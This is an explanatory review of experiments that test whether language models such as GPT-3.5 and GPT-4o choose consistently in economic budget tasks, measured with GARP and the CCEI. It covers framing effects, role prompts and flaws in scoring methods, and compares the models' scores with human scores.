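People can make mistakes that have nothing to do with their preferences. Choi and colleagues list miscalculating a payoff and failing to carry out an intended choice among the possible causes of violations. Someone using a mouse may click slightly to one side of the spot they want, so the researchers treated any two bundles within one point of each other as the same. This allows for small slips, but a single large one can still lower the score for the whole run.

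A model that writes its answer as text can't make the mouse errors that people can make on a graph, which gives it an advantage. In the parallel experiment, people also answered in numbers. They could still mistype, but mouse errors can't explain the model's lead there.

Models sometimes get to redo invalid answers when people don't. Wang and colleagues discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or did not add up to 100 points, and kept asking until they had 25 valid answers. This could hide carelessness, but it hardly mattered in their main condition, where only one run, by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, contained invalid answers.

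Payment is a more obvious difference, since nobody can pay a model. But if payment makes people more careful, it raises their scores and makes the model's lead harder to achieve. A higher chance of payment also didn't go with higher human scores. In the parallel experiment, one person in 30 received a bonus based on one of their 100 decisions, so each decision had a 1 in 3,000 chance of counting. In the Dutch experiment, each decision had a 1 in 25 chance, yet the scores were much lower.

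The comparison is closest to fair in the food domain, because people knew that their choices of meat and tomatoes were hypothetical and that their bonus for that section was fixed at $50. The model's lead was largest there, at 0.036. Lack of interest may have lowered the human scores, but people did almost as badly in the social domain, where their choices could cost them real money.

Wang and colleagues described an imaginary payment in their prompts, telling the models that one round would determine a payoff. They found that leaving this out made no substantial difference to consistency. Raising the imaginary stakes did not improve consistency either, and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, became less consistent as the stakes rose.

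### What the score predicts in people

The Dutch study, by Choi and colleagues, is one of those that link the CCEI to wealth. Households in which the person handling the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, age and other characteristics. The estimate comes from about 500 households and is fairly imprecise, but it changed little when the researchers added further controls, such as past income.

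This correlation was found among people and may not carry over to a model. Someone who pays attention to prices in an experiment may also do so when choosing a mortgage, because both tasks use the same habits and abilities. A model can be good at one task and poor at a closely related one. GPT-3.5 scored 0.999 in the food domain despite its mistake about the price of meat. Its score is therefore much weaker evidence of good financial judgment than the same score would be for a person.

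### A Turing test on the scores

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model's scores could be told apart from human ones. They called this a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation, but their version compared only scores. The researchers drew one CCEI score at random from a model's runs and one from the people in the parallel experiment, checked which was more common among people, and repeated this 10,000 times. A model passed if its score was at least as common among people as the human score in more than half of the draws.

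All four models passed in both the risk and the social task, and random choosers failed. But on average, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored significantly higher than people in both tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B scored significantly lower in the risk task.

The test is easy to pass because the most common human score is 1. In the risk task, 61% of people had no violations, so a model that always scores 1 will tie with the human score in 61% of draws and beat it in the other 39%. A person compared with another person would do worse, because in about 24% of draws the first would have a violation and the second would not, and the first would count as less human. Any model with a perfect score in more than half of its runs will always pass.

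A one-line program that puts 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, would pass the test perfectly. The test uses only the final scores, so it can't distinguish that program from a person who thinks hard about every round. Failing would be informative, as it is for random choosers, but passing reveals almost nothing about how a model made its choices.

Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, point out the same weakness. A model that always gives the most common human answer does very well on this kind of test while missing everyone who answers differently, so they also measured how closely the full distribution of a model's answers matched the distribution among people.

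In one task, Saxena and colleagues tested language models and *decision models*, which assign a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. The task used two survey questions about how a household would respond if its earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%, with seven possible answers, such as spending some of the money and saving some. The models' answers were compared with those of 1,000 US households. Although the task concerns consumer spending, it has no prices or budget lines, so it is not a budget experiment and a CCEI cannot be calculated from the answers.

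The four leading decision models matched the spread of human answers better than the language models did in all 36 comparisons, but on the Turing test they did significantly better in 6, significantly worse in 7, and about the same in 23. A simple rule that gives all seven answers equal probability also matched the human spread better than most of the language models did.

Comparing the full spread of CCEI scores would raise a similar problem for GPT-4o. It averaged 1.000 in the risk task, so its runs show almost none of the variation found among the 39% of people who contradicted themselves.

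## Does consistency survive a change in how the budgets are presented?

GPT-3.5 became less consistent when Chen and colleagues changed how the budgets were presented. In one version they stated the prices the other way round, and in another they replaced the free choice with a menu of 11 options. Either change cut the model's average CCEI from almost 1 to about 0.85, while people who took the same versions still averaged about 0.95 or higher. Two large models from 2024 and 2025 stayed consistent when given a menu, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the price-wording test on a newer model.

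Economists call the effect of presentation on choices *framing*. GARP depends only on the budgets and the chosen bundles, so if a new presentation doesn't change the budgets, a chooser with stable preferences should score as well as before.

### One budget in two wordings

The original prompts gave prices in units per point, such as 0.80 dollars for each point in Asset A. The alternative wording gave the same prices in points per unit, so that every 1.25 points in Asset A returned 1 dollar.

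| | Units per point | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Asset A | 1 point returns 0.80 dollars | 1.25 points return 1 dollar |
| Asset B | 1 point returns 0.20 dollars | 5 points return 1 dollar |
| 90 points on A | 90 × 0.80 = 72 dollars | 90 ÷ 1.25 = 72 dollars |
| 10 points on B | 10 × 0.20 = 2 dollars | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 dollars |

A given split of the 100 points buys the same bundle under both wordings. But the larger number belongs to the cheaper good when prices are in units per point, and to the more expensive good when they are in points per unit.

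Chen and colleagues rounded the restated prices to two decimals, so a rate of 0.83 dollars per point became 1.20 points per dollar instead of 1.2048. Since every restated price was at least 1 point per dollar, the rounding error never exceeded 0.5%, far too small to explain GPT-3.5's results with the new wording.

| Domain | Mean CCEI | Runs with a CCEI below 0.9 | Mean demand correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
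| Risk | 0.901 | 34% | −0.053 |
| Time | 0.884 | 48% | −0.116 |
| Social | 0.698 | 88% | 0.267 |
| Food | 0.894 | 49% | −0.499 |

With the original wording, the mean CCEI was at least 0.997 in every domain and the demand correlation was close to −1. The social score of 0.698 is slightly below the average of about 0.72 for random choosers on budgets drawn the same way. Chen and colleagues considered the choices too inconsistent for estimating preferences.

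In the social domain, the correlation even became positive, meaning the model tended to buy relatively more of a good when its relative price rose. A wish to be fair would not produce this correlation. Suppose each point returns 0.80 dollars to the decision maker or 0.20 dollars to the stranger. Someone who wants equal payoffs keeps 20 points and gives away 80, so both get 16 dollars. They spend more points on the more expensive good but still buy equal quantities of both. To get a positive correlation, a chooser has to buy more of the expensive good than of the other, like the chooser in the first two-round example.

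With this wording, GPT-3.5 could work out the result of a given allocation, but it still did not choose consistent allocations. When the researchers asked how many dollars 90 points would return at 1.25 points per dollar, it correctly answered 72. They again asked each comprehension question 25 times and found no misunderstandings.

Some of the comprehension questions asked for an allocation and a reason, and in the printed answers GPT-3.5 divided the same budget differently depending on how the rates were stated. In the time domain, a point returned 0.80 dollars today or 0.20 dollars in a month. When the rates were given as units per point, GPT-3.5 put 75 points on today and 25 on next month, which gives 60 dollars now and 5 later. When they were given as points per unit, it put 40 on today and 60 on next month, which gives 32 dollars now and 12 later. Its stated reason was that it was "betting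 on the potential to earn more returns in the future", although a point returned four times as much today.

The new wording did not make every answer worse. In the food domain, GPT-3.5 avoided its earlier mistake about the price of meat and correctly described the rate for meat as more favourable.

The two answers about today and next month do not violate GARP, because both bundles lie on the same budget line. The low scores come from contradictions between rounds that all used the new wording. Chen and colleagues scored each wording separately, so they did not test whether choices under one wording contradicted choices under the other. Combining the two sets of choices could not have raised the scores.

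### Eleven options instead of a budget line

In the menu version, each round offered 11 bundles spaced evenly along the budget line. At rates of 0.80 and 0.20 dollars per point, the menu would run (0, 20), (8, 18), (16, 16) and so on up to (80, 0), where the first number is the dollars from Asset A. Each step moves 10 points from Asset B to Asset A. (The formula in the appendix would put most of the options off the budget line, but it probably just lacks a pair of brackets, as the main text describes them as points on the line.)

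| Domain | Mean CCEI | Runs with a CCEI below 0.9 | Mean demand correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.843 | 51% | −0.589 |
| Time | 0.908 | 32% | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.871 | 33% | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.780 | 55% | −0.533 |

Averaged over the four domains, GPT-3.5 scored about the same with menus as with points per unit, but with menus its lowest score was in food rather than the social domain. The demand correlations stayed clearly negative, so the model still tended to buy more of whichever good was cheaper. However, it spent everything on one good much more often than in the original version.

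Besides changing the number of options, the menu version listed only the amounts, with no points or exchange rates, so the model had to work out from the options how much of one good it would have to give up to get more of the other. The prompt also ended with "Which is the best?" instead of "What is your allocation?", which may suggest that one option is correct. The results can't show which of these changes lowered the scores.

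A menu can also make a consistent chooser look inconsistent. Someone whose favourite point lies between two options has to take one of them, and two such choices can contradict each other. Chen and colleagues note this problem, citing the experiment on children by Harbaugh and colleagues. This problem probably explains very little of the fall in consistency, because people's scores hardly changed when they chose from menus with the same spacing.

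### How much did people's scores fall?

Chen and colleagues assigned people to the three versions at random. They then put the people's scores and the model's scores into one *regression*, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor adds to or subtracts from an outcome. For the price wording, the estimate was:

> CCEI = a constant for the domain + 0.024 G − 0.027 W − 0.127 G × W

G is 1 for a run by GPT-3.5 and 0 for a person. W is 1 if prices were in points per unit (the new wording) and 0 if they were in units per point. The new wording therefore lowered people's scores by 0.027 and GPT-3.5's by 0.027 + 0.127 = 0.154. The extra fall of 0.127 has a standard error of 0.010, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

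For menus, the regression estimates a fall of 0.009 for people, which is not statistically significant, and 0.147 for GPT-3.5. When they test each domain separately, Chen and colleagues report significant falls for people in the risk and time domains with both changes.

The averages over the four domains show how the ranking reversed. The human figures for the two new versions are the original average minus the estimated falls.

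| Presentation | Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Mean CCEI, people |
|---|---|---|
| Units per point | 0.998 | 0.974 |
| Points per unit | 0.844 | 0.947 |
| Menu of 11 options | 0.851 | 0.965 |

GPT-3.5 scored 0.024 higher than people on consistency in the original version, but about 0.10 lower with the new price wording and 0.11 lower with menus. Its response to prices also weakened more than people's did. With points per unit, its average demand correlation went from −0.97 to −0.10, while theirs went only from −0.74 to about −0.70. The finding that GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than people therefore holds for only one of the three presentations.

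### Equal splits and "all or nothing"

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on patterns from its training text when a task was unfamiliar. Phrases such as "50-50 split" and "equal split" are common in writing about dividing things, so the unusual price wording may have led the model to choose closer to the midpoint. Lists of options may instead have triggered an association with "all or nothing", leading it to favour the first or last option. The researchers call these explanations speculative and did not test them.

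These habits are at most part of the explanation, because neither would lower the score if the model always followed it. A constant 50-50 split gives a CCEI of 1 and a demand correlation of −1, whereas GPT-3.5's correlations with points per unit were mostly near 0. Always taking the first option on the menu means spending everything on the second good, which is also perfectly consistent. Contradictions arise when a chooser follows a habit in some rounds but not others, or switches between the two ends of the menu for reasons unrelated to prices.

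Points per unit is also probably a familiar way to state a price, since shops price goods in dollars per kilogram. It is less usual for investments, where people normally talk about the return on each dollar. The food results fit this only in part. Demand kept its strongest link to prices for food, but the food CCEI was no higher than the risk CCEI.

Chen and colleagues mention other possible causes, including biases in training data and a tendency of language models to rely on accidental patterns that fail on a different task. One such pattern could be treating the larger exchange rate as the better one, which works when rates are given in units per point but fails when they are given in points per unit. Such a habit would fit the positive correlation in the social domain.

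### Four newer models

Wang and colleagues varied the presentation for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Qwen about 7 billion and DeepSeek-V3 671 billion. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. In the standard multi-turn version, the models could name any split of the 100 points. They were also tested with the single prompt and with a menu of 21 options. The table gives the mean CCEI over 100 runs.

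| Model and task | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Menu of 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
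| Qwen2.5-7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The menu, like the single prompt, made the small models significantly less consistent in both tasks, while the large models' consistency barely changed. Wang and colleagues summarise each change in presentation with a sensitivity score, the share of comparisons in which the average CCEI changed significantly. For the single prompt it is 75%, or six of eight comparisons, but two of those six are tiny improvements by the large models in the social task. The other four are drops of 0.105 to 0.241 in the small models' scores.

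Some changes to the prompt matter less. When the researchers removed the imaginary payment from the risk task and replaced the instruction to "maximize your payoff" with a request for the solutions "you like most", GPT-4o's average fell by only 0.004.

Wang and colleagues conclude that progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o eliminated the harm done by menus. This is plausible, but GPT-4o also had an easier menu. Its menu listed the same 21 splits of the 100 points in every round, from (0, 100) to (100, 0) in steps of 5, and the prompt stated the exchange rates. GPT-3.5's menus listed different payoffs each time, without exchange rates. GPT-4o also answered one question at a time, while GPT-3.5 probably got them all in a single prompt. To show that the problem has gone, researchers would have to give GPT-4o the original menus.

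The easier menu gave the small models all the price information they had in the standard version and allowed almost any split they might choose. Their scores still fell, so a lack of price information can't be the cause. The list itself may have distracted them, or the closing question may have, since this prompt also asked "Which is the best?"

Size may not be what separates the two pairs of models, because they also come from different developers and had different training.

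### Could the models copy their earlier answers?

If a model answers one question at a time and sees its earlier replies, by round 10 it has nine examples of how it divided the points. Language models often continue a pattern already in their text, so a model that has written 50 and 50 nine times may well write it again. Since any fixed split satisfies GARP, a model could get a perfect score by copying its first answer 24 times, without using the prices.

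In the single-prompt version, the model can still refer back to the answers it has already written, so comparing the two versions can't show how much the models relied on their earlier answers. The low scores do show that the small models weren't simply copying in the single prompt. If Qwen2.5-7B had repeated one split throughout, it would have scored 1 in the risk task, not 0.739.

The small models may have scored low in the single-prompt version because they lost track of which prices went with which answer. To answer question 17, a model has to find the right pair of exchange rates among 25 similar sentences. In the standard version, it gets one question at a time, so the rates it needs are always in the latest message. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the single prompt lacked room for step-by-step reasoning, but the models could not write out any reasoning in the standard version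 either, because the instructions told them to answer in a fixed format without notes or comments.

The models could also have copied the worked example in the prompts, which put 90 points on one side and 10 on the other. Wang and colleagues tested its influence by leaving it out. This made no significant difference in the risk task. In the social task, GPT-4o became slightly more consistent without the example, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B became less consistent.

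Asking each question in a new conversation would prevent the model from copying its earlier answers. It would also meet a condition of Andrews's proof about exact ties. If choices depend on earlier answers, the proof does not apply, and a CCEI of 1 is slightly weaker evidence that the run satisfies GARP.

An easier check would be to mix answers from different runs, as Chen and colleagues did for GPT-3.5. If a model copies its first answer throughout each run, and that first answer differs between runs, each run will look consistent on its own but the mixed answers will contradict one another. The same check on the newer models' answers would show whether their high scores depend on such copying.

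A model may have copied its earlier choices, which makes its score weaker evidence that it weighed the two goods afresh in each round. This is not a reason to throw out the score, because people also remember their earlier choices, and some deliberately stick to one split.

### Price wording in newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the price-wording test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Wang and colleagues used units per point in all their budget prompts, so their results can't show whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 would have had GPT-3.5's problem. Andrews's August 2026 review of the evidence on budget choices doesn't mention a repeat either. Newer models may well handle both wordings, since GPT-3.5 already understood the exchange rates when asked about them directly, but a high score with units per point isn't enough to establish that they do.

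Other experiments suggest that wording can still affect models' economic choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to infer how much they would pay for features such as a view or access to a club, then paraphrased the prompts in three ways. The inferred amounts shifted, most of all for a Llama model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model's choices are coherent about economic content and whether they stay the same when economically irrelevant features change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the results of revealed-preference tests on language models "prompt-, model-, version-, and domain-sensitive".

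The closest work on more recent models concerns *money illusion*, the tendency to judge sums of money by their face value instead of by what they will buy. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, survey questions from a 1997 study of people. The 12 scenarios cover matters such as earnings and transactions. Like the price-wording test, these questions test whether the way an amount is expressed affects a model's answers, but they do not present a series of budgets, so they do not produce a CCEI.

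## Do scores differ between models and between assigned roles?

Models differ in how consistently they choose. Of the four that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025, the two large ones scored almost exactly 1 and the two small ones scored closer to what people score. Telling a model to play a role, such as an elderly person or a mathematician, made no measurable difference to consistency in the two best-documented experiments. A third experiment reports that consistency fell sharply in expert roles, but its figures contradict one another.

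### Four models and one group of people

In their standard version, Wang and colleagues asked one question at a time, ran each task 100 times per model, and also asked comprehension questions. They left the temperature at each model's default, which was 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3.

The human scores used for comparison come from people who saw the original price wording in the GPT-3.5 experiment. They averaged 0.980 on risk decisions and 0.967 on social decisions.

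| Model | Mean CCEI, risk | Compared with people | Mean CCEI, social | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | higher | 0.994 | higher |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | higher | 0.999 | higher |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | lower | 0.968 | no significant difference |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | no significant difference | 0.994 | higher |

The differences marked "higher" or "lower" are significant at the 1% level after correcting for eight comparisons. In the other two cases, the averages are practically identical.

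Llama scored 0.027 lower than people in the risk task, about as much as people's scores fell when Chen and colleagues reworded the prices. The gap also depends on the human sample. Wang and colleagues list earlier human averages for risk from 0.881 to 0.980, so Llama did worse than this group of Americans but better than the Dutch adults.

The two large models scored slightly lower in the social task than in the risk task, and the two small ones scored higher. The tasks differed in both their goods and their instructions. The instruction in the risk task was to "maximize your payoff", and in the social task it was to give the solutions "you like most". Either difference could explain the gap between a model's two scores.

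### The PyGAAMAS scores

A second set of scores covers more models but is much harder to interpret. *PyGAAMAS*, a Python project for testing the social behaviour of agents built on language models, includes a 25-round investment game in which the model divides 100 points between two assets whose returns change each round. The project's developers ran the game 30 times per model at temperature 0.

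| Model | CCEI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1:7b | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, Mistral-Small, Mixtral 8x7B | next highest |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 to 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.15 to 0.83 |

The lowest of these scores are surprisingly low. Random choosers averaged about 0.72 on the budgets Chen and colleagues used, so a score of 0.15 or 0.2 on similar budgets would be far worse than chance.

The project's formula may explain this. It calculates the budget by multiplying the points on each asset by that asset's return per point, which treats the return as a price, even though a higher return means a lower price.

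The mix-up can reverse the scores. Suppose Asset A returns 0.80 dollars per point and Asset B 0.20 in one round, and these returns swap in the next. A sensible investor might put 90 points on the better asset each time and 10 on the other. This gives 72 dollars from A and 2 from B in the first round, and the reverse in the second. At the first round's prices of 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, the second bundle would have cost 362.5 points, more than the 100 available, so the choices are consistent. Under the project's formula, the first choice has a "cost" of 74 in that round and the second a "cost" of only 26. The reverse happens in the other round, so the investor appears to contradict themselves and scores 26/74, or 0.35.

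| Points on the better asset in both rounds | Correct CCEI | CCEI from the project's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1 |

If the code follows the stated formula, a model could score 1.0 for splitting its points evenly but only 0.2 for investing sensibly. The low scores for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 might then mean that these models responded to returns, the opposite of what the project concludes. The only way to find out is to rescore the models' choices, and until someone does, the table is poor evidence about which model is more consistent.

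### Reasoning models and models from 2026

DeepSeek-R1 is a *reasoning model*, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The available scores aren't enough to tell whether such models do well on this task, as might be expected since it involves arithmetic. Apart from the PyGAAMAS results, the main evidence is an experiment on OpenAI's o1-mini, and that experiment also has problems (discussed below).

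Nobody seems to have published a CCEI on ordinary two-good budgets for a model released in 2026. The newest models with such scores date from the first half of 2025. Wang and colleagues tested the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, and PyGAAMAS includes GPT-4.5 and Qwen3. In an August 2026 review, Andrews still relies on the GPT-3.5 averages as the main figures for budget choices. A separate line of work compares 39 models on moral questions.

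Researchers have tested newer models for other kinds of consistency:

- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether models' choices between gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility. One of these is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Andrews reports that violations were widespread, but that models did substantially better when they used more reasoning.
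- Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models, up to GPT 5.4, choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they chose. They measured how often three options formed a cycle, and found fewer cycles in more capable models.
- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* has twelve models pick from short lists of portfolios.
- A post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, describes 25,920 queries to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models tended to pick the safer of two gambles when asked to choose, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth.

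The first two results suggest that newer models would do at least as well as GPT-4o on the standard budget task. The last suggests that a perfect score on that task would be weak evidence of how well a model does on other tasks. People show the same reversal between choosing and pricing, and budget experiments can't detect it because they collect only one kind of answer.

### When the best models all score 1

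GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000 in the risk task. They may be equally consistent, or one may be much more consistent in ways that 25 easy rounds don't reveal. Because of this *ceiling problem*, which already affected the comparison between GPT-3.5 and people, the test can identify inconsistent choosers but can't rank the consistent ones.

Average scores hide some differences that pass rates show. GPT-3.5's averages in the risk and social tasks differed by only 0.001, but 5 runs failed in the risk task and 19 in the social task. Once every run passes, pass rates can't show differences either.

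Longer runs would make differences between models easier to detect. Suppose one model makes a contradictory choice in 1% of rounds and another in 0.1%, and that a single such choice fails the run. With 25 rounds, the first model fails 22% of its runs and the second 2.5%. With 250 rounds, they fail 92% and 22%. Few people would sit through 250 rounds, but running a model for that many costs little. Andrews similarly notes that the published tests use two goods and few budgets, and that tests with more of each would be more demanding.

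Adding goods makes the test harder in a different way, because a chooser can then fail through a longer cycle, like the one with apples, bananas and cherries. To avoid such cycles, a model has to keep its choices consistent across many rounds at once. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) discusses an experiment of this kind on people, with 50 rounds and three goods.

A harder test, with more rounds or goods, would not distinguish between two models that each follow a fixed rule, such as an equal split, because both would still pass. It can only rank models by how often they make inconsistent choices.

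### Playing a child or a mathematician

A role in the prompt could affect consistency. The model might imitate the mistakes it associates with that kind of person, or the extra instructions might distract it from the prices.

Chen and colleagues tested eight demographic roles on GPT-3.5. They changed only the phrase "human decision maker", replacing it with:

- a male or a female decision maker
- a young child or an elderly decision maker
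- a decision maker with an elementary school or a college education
- an Asian or an African American decision maker

None of the roles changed GPT-3.5's average CCEI, how strongly it responded to prices, or the preferences researchers estimated from its choices. It bought much the same things in the role of a young child as in the role of an elderly person.

Unlike the model, people showed differences in scores and preferences between demographic groups, both in the researchers' own sample and in earlier studies. Chen and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid offensive output may have removed such differences, though they did not test this. They also see the result as some reassurance that the model treats groups of users fairly. This conclusion goes too far, because the prompts assigned the model a role but did not describe the user. A fairness test would keep the model's role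 fixed and vary the description of the user.

Wang and colleagues used the same eight roles and added six occupations. For each occupation, the prompt named the job and then listed its core and supplemental tasks. A mathematician's tasks included designing and analysing encryption systems. The study compared each of the 14 roles with the version without a role, across four models and two experimental tasks, for a total of 112 comparisons.

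If roles had no effect, about six of the 112 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. After the correction, none of the differences was significant, even at the 10% level.

This is strong evidence against large role effects, but small ones could have gone unnoticed, especially in Llama. When the researchers gave Llama a menu in the social task, its average score fell by 0.032, with a p-value of 0.033 after correction for only eight comparisons. If a role had lowered the score by the same amount, the effect might not have been significant after correction for 112 comparisons. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were at the ceiling in the risk task, so a role could only have lowered their scores or left them unchanged.

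The roles did change the models' choices in a second set of experiments, which used four standard games instead of budgets. One was the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split $100 with another. One of the four games has two parts, so the experiments covered five decisions and 280 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Share in which the role made a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Consistency scores in the budget tasks | 0% |
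| Choices in the games, all roles | 35.7% |
| Choices in the games, demographic roles | 26.3% |
| Choices in the games, occupations | 48.3% |

Roles mattered most when the model stated the minimum offer it would accept from another player, where 51.8% of comparisons were significant. They mattered least in the public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, with 12.5% of comparisons significant. Occupations had a greater effect, which may come from the jobs themselves or just from the longer prompts.

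The 0% and 35.7% figures are less directly comparable than they look, because a model could buy very different things when assigned the role of a mathematician and still have a CCEI of 1. We can't tell from the CCEI alone whether the roles also changed what the four models bought.

A role that changes a model's choices does not necessarily make the model represent that group well. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a model given an identity tends to sound like outsiders describing that group. They also cite other work in which assigning either a male or a female role could shift answers in the same direction, compared with assigning neither. They recommend leaving roles out of the prompt unless the research question needs them.

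### Do expert roles do harm?

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reaches the opposite conclusion about occupations. Wen used system instructions to give o1-mini agents the role of a biotechnology expert, an economist, or a "basic" agent with no speciality, which served as the control. Each agent completed 100 runs of 25 rounds.

| Agent | GARP violations | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|
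| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent (new) | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |
| GPT, credited to Chen and colleagues | 3 | 0.873 |

Wen concludes that specialisation causes a "rationality shift", in which pursuing the goals of its field makes an expert agent less consistent overall. Andrews's review repeats the finding that expert roles reduce compliance with GARP.

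The violation counts give little support for this. The first basic agent had 99 violations, more than the biotechnology expert and only one fewer than the economist. If o1-mini failed almost every run without an expert role, the role can't be the main reason for the failures. Wen's case therefore depends on the CCEI averages, where the gap between the basic agents and the experts is very large.

Those averages don't fit the counts. If three of GPT's 100 runs failed, the other 97 scored 1, so the average must be at least 0.97, but Wen gives 0.873. Chen and colleagues reported 0.997 to 0.999. Counting individual contradictions instead of failed runs doesn't explain the gap, because three contradictions can cause at most three runs to fail.

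The biotechnology expert's score has a similar problem. If 88 runs failed, the 12 that passed contribute 0.12 to the average, so the other 88 must average below 0.01. On budgets like those in the GPT-3.5 experiment, no run can score below 0.10, because the whole budget buys 10 units of even the most expensive good, and 10 units of any good cost at least 10 points in every other round. Wen's prices may have had a wider range, but a scoring error seems more likely than choices this bad.

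The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Wen gives the example of a biotechnology agent that spends too much on safety equipment. To violate GARP, the agent would have to put safety first in some rounds and not in others, and Wen doesn't explain why an expert role would cause that.

| | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Wen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | o1-mini |
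| Roles | 8 demographic | the same 8, plus 6 occupations | biotechnology expert, economist |
| Change to the prompt | one phrase | one phrase, plus a list of tasks for occupations | role and constraints, wording not published |
| Statistical test of the role's effect | yes | yes, corrected for 112 comparisons | none |
| Reported effect on consistency | none | none | CCEI falls from about 0.9 to 0.3 or lower |

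The finding that roles don't change consistency is much better supported. It comes from two experiments that together cover five models, with published prompts and proper tests. An effect as large as the one Wen reports would have been obvious in any of those models.

Expert roles might lower the scores of o1-mini, which neither of the other teams tested. Long instructions about a profession could also lower scores more than the short ones Chen and colleagues used. Someone could check both by giving o1-mini the prompts from Wang and colleagues, with and without an occupation, and publishing the choices along with the scores.

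## Does a high score show preferences or a simple rule?

A high consistency score can't show whether a model has preferences over the goods or just follows a simple rule for dividing the points, because many simple rules satisfy GARP. GPT-3.5's choices came close to one such rule, putting points on each good in proportion to the number of units a point buys. Chen and colleagues estimated the model's preferences but did not compare them with this rule, so the comparison here is a new calculation from their published formulas and estimates.

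### Rules that never produce a contradiction

Suppose a chooser always puts 50 points on each good. The points spent on the two goods, p_A·a and p_B·b, add up to 100, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The even split therefore maximizes (p_A·a) × (p_B·b). Since prices don't change within a round, it also maximizes a × b.

At any prices, a chooser who splits the budget evenly between two goods buys exactly what someone maximising a × b would buy, where a and b are the quantities of the two goods. Economists call a × b a *Cobb-Douglas* utility function, and anyone maximising such a function spends a fixed share of the budget on each good. By Afriat's theorem, the even split therefore always gets a CCEI of 1.

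Many other rules pass too. With two goods, it is enough that the rule sets the split from relative prices alone and never moves points away from a good that has become relatively cheaper. To see why, compare two rounds. Let u be the number of units of A that a point buys in round 2 divided by the number in round 1, and v the same ratio for B. Suppose A has become relatively cheaper, so u > v, and the share of points on A has gone from s₁ to s₂, with s₂ ≥ s₁. As fractions of the budget, the two cross-costs are:

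> round 2's bundle at round 1's prices: c = s₂u + (1 − s₂)v
>
> round 1's bundle at round 2's prices: d = s₁/u + (1 − s₁)/v

Because u > v and s₂ ≥ s₁, c is at least s₁u + (1 − s₁)v. Multiplying a weighted average of two positive numbers by the average of their reciprocals, with the same weights, always gives at least 1, so c × d ≥ 1. If one round's bundle was strictly affordable in the other round, the reverse can't be true, so no pair of rounds can contradict each other.

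The table shows the choices that five rules produce in a round where a point buys 0.80 units of A or 0.20 units of B. For each rule, it also gives the utility function that would lead to the same choices, with weight α and curvature ρ in Chen and colleagues' notation.

| Rule | Points on A and B | Units bought | Equivalent utility | α | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the points on each good | 50 and 50 | 40 and 10 | a × b | 0.5 | 0 |
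| In proportion to units per point | 80 and 20 | 64 and 4 | √a + √b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything on the cheaper good | 100 and 0 | 80 and 0 | a + b | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal quantities | 20 and 80 | 16 and 16 | the smaller of a and b | 0.5 | minus infinity |
| Everything on A | 100 and 0 | 80 and 0 | a | 1 | any |

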